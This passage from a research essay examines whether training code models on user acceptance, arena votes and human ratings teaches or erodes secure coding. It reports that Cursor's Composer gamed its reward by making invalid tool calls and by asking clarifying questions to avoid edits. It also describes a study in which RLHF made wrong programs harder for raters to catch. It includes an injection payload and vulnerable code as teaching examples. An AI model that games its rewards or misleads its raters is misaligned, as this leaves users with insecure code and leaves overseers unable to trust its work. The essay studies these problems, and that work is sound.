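Here *c* is the code in the editor, *s* is the suggestion (or the choice to show nothing), and *π* is the probability that the model makes that choice. *J* is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. The user's reaction enters only through the reward *R*, so a flaw that doesn't affect the reaction has no effect on training.

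Because training needs fresh user reactions, Cursor takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. A colleague's review of the code, or an attack on it, will usually come too late to be included in that data.

The Tab model trained this way makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes measured on comparable use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

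### When a suggestion is worth showing

Suppose the model earns *a* when the user accepts a suggestion, loses *b* when the user rejects it, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$pa - (1-p)b = p(a+b) - b$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In their example, Jain and colleagues set the reward at 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, which puts the threshold at 25 per cent. The average reward is then *p* − 0.25.

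The table applies this to the two functions that add a student. The acceptance chances are invented.

| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Function A (joins strings), nobody notices the flaw | 35% | +0.10 |
| Function A, one developer in five notices and rejects it | 28% | +0.03 |
| Function B (prepared statement), as welcome as A | 35% | +0.10 |
| Function B, slightly less welcome | 30% | +0.05 |
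| Function B, much less welcome | 22% | −0.03 |

If nobody notices the flaw and developers like both functions equally, both get the same reward and training favours neither. If developers find function B slightly less familiar, function A gets a higher reward, and training shifts the model towards string joining. At 22 per cent, function B falls below the threshold, so the model gets a higher reward for showing nothing than for showing the secure version.

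Developers who notice the flaw have the opposite effect. If a share *q* of them notice it and reject function A, function B, the secure version, earns more whenever its chance of acceptance is above (1 − *q*) times the chance function A would have if nobody noticed the flaw. If one developer in five notices, function B's chance of acceptance can be up to a fifth lower than that, and it will still earn at least as much as function A.

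Showing no suggestion earns a reward of 0 whatever the developer then types, whether that is a prepared statement or a query built by joining strings.

Protections that take extra lines face a further difficulty. Here are two suggestions for opening a file inside "/safedir":

```python
# Shorter suggestion
path = os.path.join("/safedir", name)
return open(path).read()

# Longer suggestion
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join("/safedir", name))
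if not path.startswith("/safedir/"):
    raise ValueError("path is outside /safedir")
return open(path).read()
```

The longer version works out where the path actually leads before it opens anything, but it also gives the user more to disagree with. Suppose each line independently has a 70 per cent chance of matching what the user wants, and the user accepts a suggestion only if every line matches. The user then accepts the two-line suggestion 49 per cent of the time and the four-line one 24 per cent of the time, which is just under the threshold.

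Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the example because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. This may offset some of the disadvantage of longer code. The company gives no figures for the security of Tab's suggestions before or after the training, so the effect on security is inferred from the reward and has not been measured.

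### Acceptance as time saved

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, reached a similar threshold from the programmer's side. They treated a suggestion as useful if it shortens the total time a programmer needs to write the code, and showed that the editor should hide it when the chance of acceptance is below

$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after a rejection} - \text{editing time after an acceptance}}$$

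Suppose a programmer waits 1 second for a suggestion and takes 5 seconds to check it. Editing an accepted suggestion takes 6 seconds, and writing the code by hand takes 30. The threshold is then (5 + 1)/(30 − 6), or 25 per cent.

The formula does not count time spent repairing vulnerabilities months later. If one accepted suggestion in 300 led to an hour of repairs, the repairs would take an average of 12 seconds per acceptance. Adding this to the editing time would double the threshold to 50 per cent. A company could include repair time only if it knew which kinds of suggestion lead to repairs.

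The researchers also had data from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who accepted about a fifth of the roughly 169,000 suggestions they saw. They point out that one could train a reward model on such data by treating each acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion. To see what this reward model would favour, they trained a model to predict acceptance and tested it on 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off at every point and looked for the fragment with the highest predicted acceptance.

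When the model was also given the first lines of the solution, the winning fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, it was only the first token (a word or part of one). Mozannar and colleagues warn that their model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short. Still, the result fits the example of the two file-opening functions, where stopping early leaves out the check.

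Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers, the team could predict acceptance with 61.9 per cent accuracy from the code and the suggestion. Accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent when the team added the programmers' own accounts of what they were doing, such as thinking or checking documentation.

A rejection is equally hard to interpret. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) explains that Copilot records a rejection when the user presses the escape key or types something different. The record is the same whether the user spotted an injection flaw or wanted another variable name.

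Developers also often accept a suggestion first and check it later, according to earlier research that *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) summarises. If they then find a flaw, the acceptance is already in the record. The paper concerns code completion in JetBrains' code editors, where users accept about 30 per cent of the suggestions they see.

### Rewards for a coding agent

Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so the user responds to a finished change instead of a few greyed-out lines. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, uses them to adjust the weights, and checks the new version on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

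The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3 per cent faster, but none of these measures assesses security.

An edit that the user keeps is stronger evidence of approval than a keystroke accepting it, because the user has had time to run the code. The user can also give a reason in a follow-up message, such as a query being open to injection, but only after noticing the problem. In the user studies, few participants mentioned security to their assistants, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

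Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its builders did not intend. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

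In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

The same could happen with missing protections, though this is an argument by analogy and Cursor reports no such case. A user who never asks for a check on file paths won't complain if it is left out, but may complain if the check wrongly blocks a file they need.

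According to Jackson and colleagues, real users are harder to cheat than a simulated environment, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This works for failures that someone notices. The team caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they would have to count path checks to catch a fall in their number.

### GitHub's use of Copilot data

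In March 2026, GitHub announced that it would train its models on data from individual Copilot users (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The policy took effect on 24 April and covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. It does not apply to the Business and Enterprise plans.

The data may include the suggestions that users accept or modify, the surrounding code, file names, comments and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub may share the data with affiliates such as its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. It had already used data from Microsoft employees for about a year and reported that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

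GitHub also expects the new data to help its models make "more accurate and secure code pattern suggestions", but it gives no security figures to support this. It could prove right, because a record of how a user modified a suggestion contains more information than a bare acceptance. If a developer replaces string joining with a prepared statement, for example, the record includes both versions. GitHub has not explained how it will turn the data into training signals, so acceptances might serve as rewards, as examples to imitate or only as a way to filter other data.

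GitHub's exclusion of business customers may also matter. Companies with their own security reviewers probably tend to buy the excluded plans, so the training data would come disproportionately from people without such reviewers.

### Code that developers keep and commit

Acceptance rates overstate how much suggested code users keep. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports on an assistant for Ansible, a tool that configures servers. Users accepted 65.9 per cent of its suggestions, or 49.1 per cent under a stricter measure that excludes suggestions they later deleted. Users therefore deleted about a quarter of the suggestions they had accepted, and a company that trained on the stricter measure would avoid rewarding those.

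The important comparison for security is between the code people keep and the code they throw away. If they throw away vulnerable code more often than secure code, a reward for the code they keep would favour secure code. The closest data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents.

The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that records their sessions and links them to their commits, the saved changes in a project's history. They had also agreed to publish the logs. The first release came out in April 2026, and by September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, with 229,000 user requests.

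Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code. In a collaborative session, both the agent and the human contributed. In a human-only session, the human wrote all the code, though often with the agent's help in understanding or debugging it. The researchers ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings in the files the commit changed.

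| Type of session | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached the commit | New findings per 1,000 committed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |
| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Human-only | 25.0% | Not applicable | 0.12 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about four times as many findings per line as human-only commits. Developers had chosen to commit all the code containing those findings, so a reward for committed code would have counted it as a success. Developers also kept a larger share of the agent's lines when vibe coding than when collaborating, even though the vibe-coded commits had more findings. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have suited the request better in those sessions, or that users may have examined it less carefully.

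These figures are observational, because developers chose how to work and may have used vibe coding for different projects, languages and kinds of file. A finding is only a match with one of the analyser's patterns, and Semgrep often disagreed with human reviewers in the comparison by Firouzi and Ghafari.

A third of all the new findings in SWE-chat came from one rule about GitHub Actions, which are automated jobs that run when a project changes. The rule flags jobs that refer to someone else's code by a label that its owner can later move to different code. This is a real risk, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent writes safe database queries. Another 13 per cent came from a rule about joining file paths in JavaScript, which is close to the "/safedir" problem.

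The size of the gap also differs between versions of the paper. The earlier version reported that vibe coding introduced 0.76 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.14 for collaborative sessions and 0.08 for human-only sessions, so the vibe-coding rate was about nine times the human-only rate. Vibe-coded commits also removed 0.52 findings per 1,000 lines and human-only commits removed 0.04, so the net increase was 0.24 for vibe coding and 0.04 for human-only work.

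The published comparison leaves out discarded code because the researchers ran Semgrep only on committed versions. Developers deleted about 30 per cent of the lines that agents wrote. If those lines had more findings than the lines they kept, commits would carry some information about security. The session logs appear to contain enough to check this, but they omit some failures because the tool does not publish a session if the user abandons all of the output.

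A developer who later reverts a change, removing it from the project, gives a clearer negative signal. But people revert changes for many reasons, and they can often repair a vulnerability without a revert. For example, replacing one function with another might remove the whole vulnerability by changing one line. A system that measures how many of the agent's lines persist would record this repair as a tiny loss.

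### Changes that another person has to approve

Some agent-written code goes through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or reject, so a second person has a chance to object. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers merged 71.5 per cent of them, ranging from 43.0 per cent for Copilot to 82.6 per cent for OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the company's older code model.

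*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection, such as those that fixed a vulnerability or added a login check. Maintainers merged 61.5 per cent of these, compared with 77.3 per cent of the rest. Rewarding an agent for merged changes would therefore seem to discourage security work.

Most of the gap, though, comes from the mix of agents. Codex produced about two thirds of the pull requests and had a high merge rate, but only 1.3 per cent of its requests concerned security. Comparing each agent's security changes with its own other changes, and weighting by how many security changes each made, reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to about 4. Maintainers merged security changes slightly more often than other changes for Codex and Cursor. For Claude Code they merged them less often, by 15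 points, but that figure is based on only about 67 security-related requests.

Maintainers also gave security changes more attention. They wrote an average of 2.5 review comments on each, compared with 1.0 for other changes, and took a median of 3.9 hours to decide, compared with about 7 minutes. Siddiq and colleagues found that complexity and wordiness were more closely linked to rejection than security terms were, so a long but sound fix may be rejected more often than a short one.

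This extra attention went to changes that were explicitly related to security. A vulnerability is more likely to go unnoticed in an ordinary change, such as a new form for adding students. The median decision time was 7 minutes, which left little time to review many of those changes, unless the developer had already read the code before opening the request. The study does not show whether maintainers rejected vulnerable changes more often than safe ones.

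### What rejected suggestions can still teach

Developers notice some insecure suggestions. *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023) drew on posts by Copilot users on GitHub and Stack Overflow, and lists insecure suggestions among the problems those users reported. In the Stanford experiment, participants with security experience copied a much smaller share of the assistant's SQL suggestions than the others.

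With enough data, even rare objections can influence training. If developers like two versions of a suggestion equally, except that one in twenty rejects the vulnerable version because of its flaw, they will accept the secure version slightly more often. Training on millions of suggestions could pick up that difference. Acceptance data may therefore push a model a little towards secure code where the flaw is well known and the secure version is no harder to use.

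A single acceptance or rejection is much weaker evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of the suggestions for some task are vulnerable, developers normally accept 30 per cent of what they see, and one in five developers shown a vulnerable suggestion notices the flaw and rejects it. Then 25.5 per cent of accepted suggestions and 31.8 per cent of rejected ones are vulnerable. Rejection barely raises the probability of a flaw, because most rejections have other causes.

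Acceptance was designed to measure whether suggestions are useful, so it would also be unfair to call it a failed measure of security. *Mellum* (2025), which describes a JetBrains completion model, uses the acceptance rate as a main quality measure, together with the share of all code that developers write using completion. Both show whether people find the tool worth using, and a company can measure security separately. Acceptance becomes a problem when it is also the reward, because training then makes suggestions more likely to be accepted even if they get worse in ways that users don't respond to. Mozannar and colleagues make the general point by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

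The differences between accepted and rejected suggestions are "not yet well understood", according to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026). A company could test whether security affects acceptance by randomly showing developers either a secure or a vulnerable version of the same suggestion, and warning them before the vulnerable code reached a real product. If developers accept the secure version 35 per cent of the time, and one in twenty of those who would otherwise accept the vulnerable version rejects it for its flaw, the company would need to show each version about 12,000 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same developers saw many of the suggestions, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of a day's requests to Tab.

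## What arena votes measure when users run the code

Arena voters choose between two answers, and some newer sites let them run both programs before voting. Running the programs reveals few vulnerabilities, because ordinary input seldom triggers them.

### One vote from request to ranking

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built an arena of this kind on top of Chatbot Arena. It had been running for over five months when their paper, *BigCodeArena*, came out in October 2025. In one session they describe, a visitor asks for an app to plan online events and collect guests' replies.

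BigCodeArena sends each request to two of its ten models and hides their names. It adds instructions that tell the models to write a complete program in a single file. The instructions don't mention security, though they do forbid grey text on a white background for web pages.

The site extracts the code from each answer, installs the libraries it needs and runs it in a sandbox, a temporary environment cut off from other systems. It shows both results at the same time so a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can then click through both programs, edit their code or ask for changes.

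The visitor with the event planner picked a date, entered a time and a video link, and typed a placeholder name. The form worked, but the visitor found the page boring and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours. In the new version, the visitor created a more detailed event and checked that it appeared in the list of upcoming events.

A visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. Visitors can also judge particular qualities, such as correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. The site then reveals the models' names. To rank the models, the researchers fit the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model and treat "both bad" as a tie.

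The site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses, a rough guide to the number of users. Zhuo and colleagues dropped conversations with fewer than two turns or no code execution, which left 4,731 votes. Fifteen volunteers took part alongside the public, and twelve of them had used Python for at least three years.

Web design accounted for 36.1 per cent of the requests. Another 27 per cent were for games, creative coding or diagrams, where a vulnerability would often do little harm. Many of the votes could therefore provide little information about security, even if every voter were an expert.

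### What running the event planner reveals and hides

The table lists six invented examples of faults that a model could introduce into an event planner. The last two assume a version that runs on a real server with many users.

| Fault | What a voter sees |
|---|---|
| A library is missing | The page does not load |
| The reply button is not connected to anything | Clicking it has no effect |
| The calendar covers the guest list | The overlap |
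| The page treats event names as HTML | Ordinary names look right |
| Any user can edit any event | The voter's own events work |
| The page's code contains the password for an email service | Invitations go out as they should |

A voter is likely to notice the first three faults within seconds. The fourth is an injection flaw, like the one in function A, but in a web page instead of a database query. Here are two ways to add an event to the list on the page:

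```javascript
// Version 1: the browser reads the name as HTML
list.innerHTML += "<li>" + eventName + "</li>";

// Version 2: the browser shows the name as plain text
const item = document.createElement("li");
item.textContent = eventName;
list.append(item);
```

If the event is called "Summer party", the two versions look the same. Now suppose somebody gives an event this name:

```
<img src="x" onerror="alert('hello')">
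```

In version 1, the browser looks for an image called "x", fails to find it and runs the code after `onerror`. That code only displays a greeting, but an attacker could use the same flaw to act on the site as whoever is viewing the list. Version 2 only displays the characters as text. Version 1 also lets users put part of an event's name in bold, which could even win it votes.

To find the fifth fault, a voter would have to create two accounts and try to change one user's event while logged in as the other. To find the sixth, the voter would have to read the code that the browser downloads, which any visitor to the finished site could also read.

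The server-side faults are probably rare in BigCodeArena, because its programs have to fit in one file and often have no server or other users. Models are also instructed to avoid web addresses that need an access key, so there are fewer secrets to leak. Votes on such programs carry almost no information about how a model handles accounts and passwords, even though people will ask the same model to build sites that need both.

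A careful voter could still type the hostile event name into both programs, but few seem to spend long enough for tests like this. Zhuo and colleagues found that 72.0 per cent of 5,557 recorded sessions with running programs lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5 per cent lasted more than two minutes. In programs that used React, a popular toolkit for web pages, visitors clicked 6 times and pressed 12 keys on average, too few to type the 38-character event name.

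### Why agreement is not accuracy

Zhuo and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by having two experts relabel 470 randomly chosen sessions. Each expert had more than five years' experience in the languages and tools involved. They did not see the original votes, had to run all the code and try out the results, and had up to 10 minutes for each comparison.

| Comparison | Same choice | Cohen's kappa |
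|---|---|---|
| First expert and original votes | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original votes | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| First expert and second expert | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the votes are not careless and that experienced programmers largely share the voters' preferences. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreements mainly to how people tried out the programs. Two programs may both run but handle input or error messages differently, and the experts did not always give those differences the same weight.

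The check measures how often the experts' preferences agree with the votes. It can't measure how accurately the votes identify the more secure program, because nobody asked the experts which program was more secure. Measuring that accuracy would require right answers established independently, such as oracle labels from a test or a security review.

Suppose voters and experts compare 100 pairs of working programs, and one program in each pair has a vulnerability. They all overlook the vulnerabilities and choose the program that looks better, so they agree on every pair. If the secure program looks better in 50 pairs, they choose it half the time. If it looks better in only 30, they choose it 30 per cent of the time but still agree on every pair.

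In the second case, an expert who noticed every flaw and always chose the secure program would agree with the voters on only 30 pairs. On pairs like these, better judgement of security would lower the agreement figure. But the 470 sessions were of all kinds, and Zhuo and colleagues do not report how many contained a vulnerability, so their figures cannot show whether the experts noticed more flaws than the voters did.

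Checks on attention have the same limit, because attentive people can still miss flaws, as the developers in CodePrefBench did. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a vote counted only if the voter had had time to read both answers. Voters in the arena's second stage passed 161 of 167 attention checks, which shows that nearly all of them were paying attention, but not that they noticed flaws.

### Choosing between completions in the editor

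In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected votes from developers at work. Their extension for the VS Code editor shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The developer votes by accepting one of them, pressing Tab for the upper or Shift+Tab for the lower. Developers who like neither keep typing. The extension puts the completions in random order and shows them only when both are ready.

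In three months, it displayed over 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The median time from display to vote was 7 seconds.

These votes avoid one weakness of ordinary acceptance data, because whatever else the developer is doing affects both completions equally. Voters also see the code in a project they know, so they may be able to tell whether a value comes from a web form or a fixed list. If one completion joins strings and the other uses a prepared statement, voters can see the difference, whereas in the event planner the two pages would look identical. Seven seconds is still very little time to think about an attack, and the voter hasn't run either completion.

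Chi and colleagues compared win rates between pairs of models across different kinds of work and programming languages. They found that 31.1 per cent of the win rates changed substantially between algorithm problems and work on websites and servers, but only 6.7 per cent did between Python and other languages. The analysis does not cover security or explain why developers choose one completion over the other.

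### Arena's web-development site

Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, opened WebDev Arena in December 2024. Visitors to the site described a web app, tried two versions side by side and voted. In *WebDev Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison shows one such pair, in which different models each wrote a tool for inspecting web pages. The two interfaces are identical, so a voter would have to use the tools or read their code to find a difference.

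Arena reported that about 26 per cent of these votes were ties, including the 18 per cent of all votes marked "both bad". It traced many of the "both bad" votes to missing libraries, code that would not compile and similar failures, so visible breakdowns strongly affect the results. Many votes came from the sample requests on the front page, so some visitors were probably trying out the site and did not plan to use the app.

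In November 2025, Arena replaced WebDev Arena with Code Arena, where models work as agents, creating and editing several files to build an app. Voters get a live preview and can read the source code. Arena says that voters assess functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, and "design, taste, and aesthetics", but it does not list security. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* similarly says that a model's position in Arena's web-development ranking benefits from anything that helps it make an appealing app that works as the user intended.

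By 9 January 2026, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) listed 95,449 votes on 34 models. Arena later sorted more than 250,000 requests by type and introduced separate rankings for them, since a model needs to do different things to build a landing page and an admin dashboard. An admin dashboard also needs access control far more than a landing page does, but a dashboard that lets everyone in looks normal to an authorized user.

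At launch, the company planned to add multi-file React projects (InfoQ, 2025). More realistic projects will give models more chances to write secure or insecure code, but voters will still judge mainly what is visible in the preview.

| | BigCodeArena | Copilot Arena | Code Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What voters see | Two running programs and their code | Two completions in their own project | Two running web apps and their code |
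| What a vote records | Overall preference, with optional ratings of particular qualities | Which completion the developer accepts | Preference based on function, usability, fidelity and design |
| Votes | 4,731 | 11,604 | 95,449 by January 2026 |

### How votes reach training

The simplest way for arena votes to reach training data is through public releases. Zhuo and colleagues have released their conversations and votes, and their paper lists the public data from other arenas: about 106,000 items from Chatbot Arena, 10,500 from WebDev Arena and 114 from Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues released so little from Copilot Arena because the votes come with pieces of users' private code. On a conference poster, they call diverse and realistic preference data "essential" for effective code models.

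Votes can also determine which reward model a company uses. Zhuo and colleagues turned their 4,731 votes into a test called BigCodeReward. A language model reads the request and both answers, then predicts whether the voter preferred A or B or saw no clear winner. The researchers ran the test with and without the programs' output, such as error logs and screenshots. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with the output. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7 to 66.2 per cent.

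These percentages, which Zhuo and colleagues call accuracy, measure agreement with voters. A judge that detected the injection flaw in version 1 and chose version 2 would be marked wrong whenever the voter had preferred version 1. A company that picked its reward model by this score would favor models that share the voters' preferences, even where the voters had missed a flaw.

Model developers also receive data directly from arenas. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. A company that serves its own model to the arena sees every request sent to that model. Other developers could ask for 20 per cent of the data involving their models, including votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent.

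To measure how much arena data helps, researchers trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data but varied the share from the arena. With no arena data, the model won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons on ArenaHard, an automatic test that uses arena requests. With 70 per cent arena data, it won 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little.

This result is only indirect evidence that training on arena data raises arena scores, though people often cite it as proof. ArenaHard results correlate closely with Chatbot Arena rankings, but no public voters judged the models in this experiment. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so it did not test a reward model built from votes. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment did not measure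 security, so it does not show how the security of a model's code changed, if at all, as its score rose.

Votes can shape a released model even if nobody trains on them. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the arena in the period before the launch of Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score has used the votes to choose its model. Two versions of a Cohere model that the researchers entered scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Part of any such gap is luck, since two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052.

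Small differences in rank are a poor basis for choosing which version of a model to release. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes was enough to change an arena ranking, and that rankings for web design were similarly fragile. If two versions differ greatly in security but hardly at all in votes, the less secure one may be released because of a few votes.

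### How to test whether secure programs win votes

No published study appears to have scanned arena answers for vulnerabilities and compared the winners with the losers. With the BigCodeArena data, a researcher could run static analysers on both final programs in each of the 4,731 votes, pick out the pairs in which the analysers flag only one program, and count how often the flagged program won. Because the analysers make many mistakes, a security specialist would have to check the findings by hand.

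If one vote in ten has such a difference and a quarter of those votes are ties, about 355 pairs would remain. That is enough to have a good chance of detecting a preference of 57.5 to 42.5 per cent, but a preference of 53 to 47 would probably go undetected. Combining data from several arenas would help.

A simple count of how often the more secure program wins could overstate or understate how much voters value security. Stronger models may write code that is both more attractive and more secure, so secure programs would win more often even if no voter had thought about security. Longer programs have more features to attract votes but also more places for a flaw, so insecure programs could win more often because of their features. The researcher should therefore compare votes within the same pair of models and between programs of similar length.

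The records of what visitors typed would be a more direct test, if they are detailed enough. A researcher could search them for stray apostrophes, HTML tags and other input that people use to probe for security flaws. If almost nobody entered any but secure programs still won more votes, the reason would have to be that voters read the code or preferred other qualities that happen to accompany security.

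## What training on fallible human judgements does to a model's code

If raters miss security flaws, training on their judgements might fail to teach security, and the model would keep writing vulnerable code about as often as before. Training might instead do harm, by making the code less secure or its flaws harder to see. Recent measurements fit the first possibility, but they fit other explanations too. The evidence of harm is much weaker. One experiment found that training made wrong programs harder for people to catch, but it covered ordinary bugs, not security flaws. No published study appears to show that preference training made a model's code less secure.

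### Wrong programs that became harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a code model's programs before and after reinforcement learning. They first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a collection of hard algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of code to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with real raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

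Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9. Nobody told them whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

After the model was trained, the raters approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share of its programs that were correct barely rose. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. They approved 29.6 per cent of incorrect programs before training and 47.9 per cent after.

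Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten raters made more errors after the model was trained, but with so few raters the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one published example, the rater recognised that the starting model's program was wrong but missed that the trained model's was too, although the starting model's passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8 per cent.

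The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow a program tested it instead, which was the check it was most likely to pass. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded for passing every test. Correctness improved, and its wrong programs misled raters much less than those from the model trained on two easy tests. This suggests that the incomplete reward caused most of the problem.

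### From hidden bugs to hidden vulnerabilities

The experiment measured correctness, not security. Its algorithm problems involved no databases, user accounts or attackers, and the model was far weaker than current ones. The reward came from tests chosen to resemble human checking, so the training on code used no human labels.

A wrong answer to an algorithm problem gets no reward until it passes the easy tests, so training pushes the model towards wrong answers that pass them. Function A, by contrast, joins strings and already passes the test with Maria, aged 20, despite its injection flaw. If no rater is looking for that flaw, training doesn't reward the model for hiding it better.

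Training could favour hidden flaws if raters caught only the visible ones, though nobody has tested this. Suppose raters reject an SQL query that is visibly built by joining strings, but miss the same flaw when a helper function elsewhere in the file builds the query. Training would then make the visible version rarer, and the model would write more of both the helper-function version and prepared statements, which avoid the flaw. The balance between them would depend on how often the model already wrote each one and how much raters liked it.

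### A dispute about the setup

In a 2026 reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that errors in the setup inflated the results. Their main criticism concerns a second task from the same study, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories.

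Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the original effect disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The experiment cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The tight limit may have favoured dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. The critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. This version of their critique includes a response from the original team, who say that many developers outside the largest laboratories also have to cut off long inputs.

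The version trained on all the tests presumably had the same limits but misled raters less, which is further evidence that the limits don't explain the whole result. The programming result is therefore useful evidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with longer inputs and real raters.

### How often current models write vulnerable code

If training taught models security well, they should rarely write vulnerable code by now. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six leading coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The requests described what the code should do but never mentioned security. The researchers then ran hidden functional tests on each program and replayed an attack against it.

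Depending on the agent, 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the programs worked, but only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent both worked and withstood the attack. At least 65 per cent of each agent's working programs were therefore vulnerable. This rate is not typical of everyday requests, because every task comes from code where human programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases.

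Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, studied ordinary web applications. He wrote 100 specifications and had two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, build an application from each one twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. Automatic scanners reported about 20 findings per application built without the paragraph, for both agents.

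Most of these findings are minor, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. About half came from a passive scan, which picks up problems such as missing security headers. High-severity findings in code the agents had written themselves were much rarer, with 103 across 200 applications.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave 500 requests to each of seven models and found flaws in 55.8 per cent of the 3,500 programs. The requests covered risky operations such as memory allocation and password hashing, and the models were mostly smaller or older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The detector, COBALT, shares its name with the company the two researchers founded. For 1,055 findings, a tool called Z3 also proved that some input would trigger the fault. A typical case is this line of C, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers:

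```c
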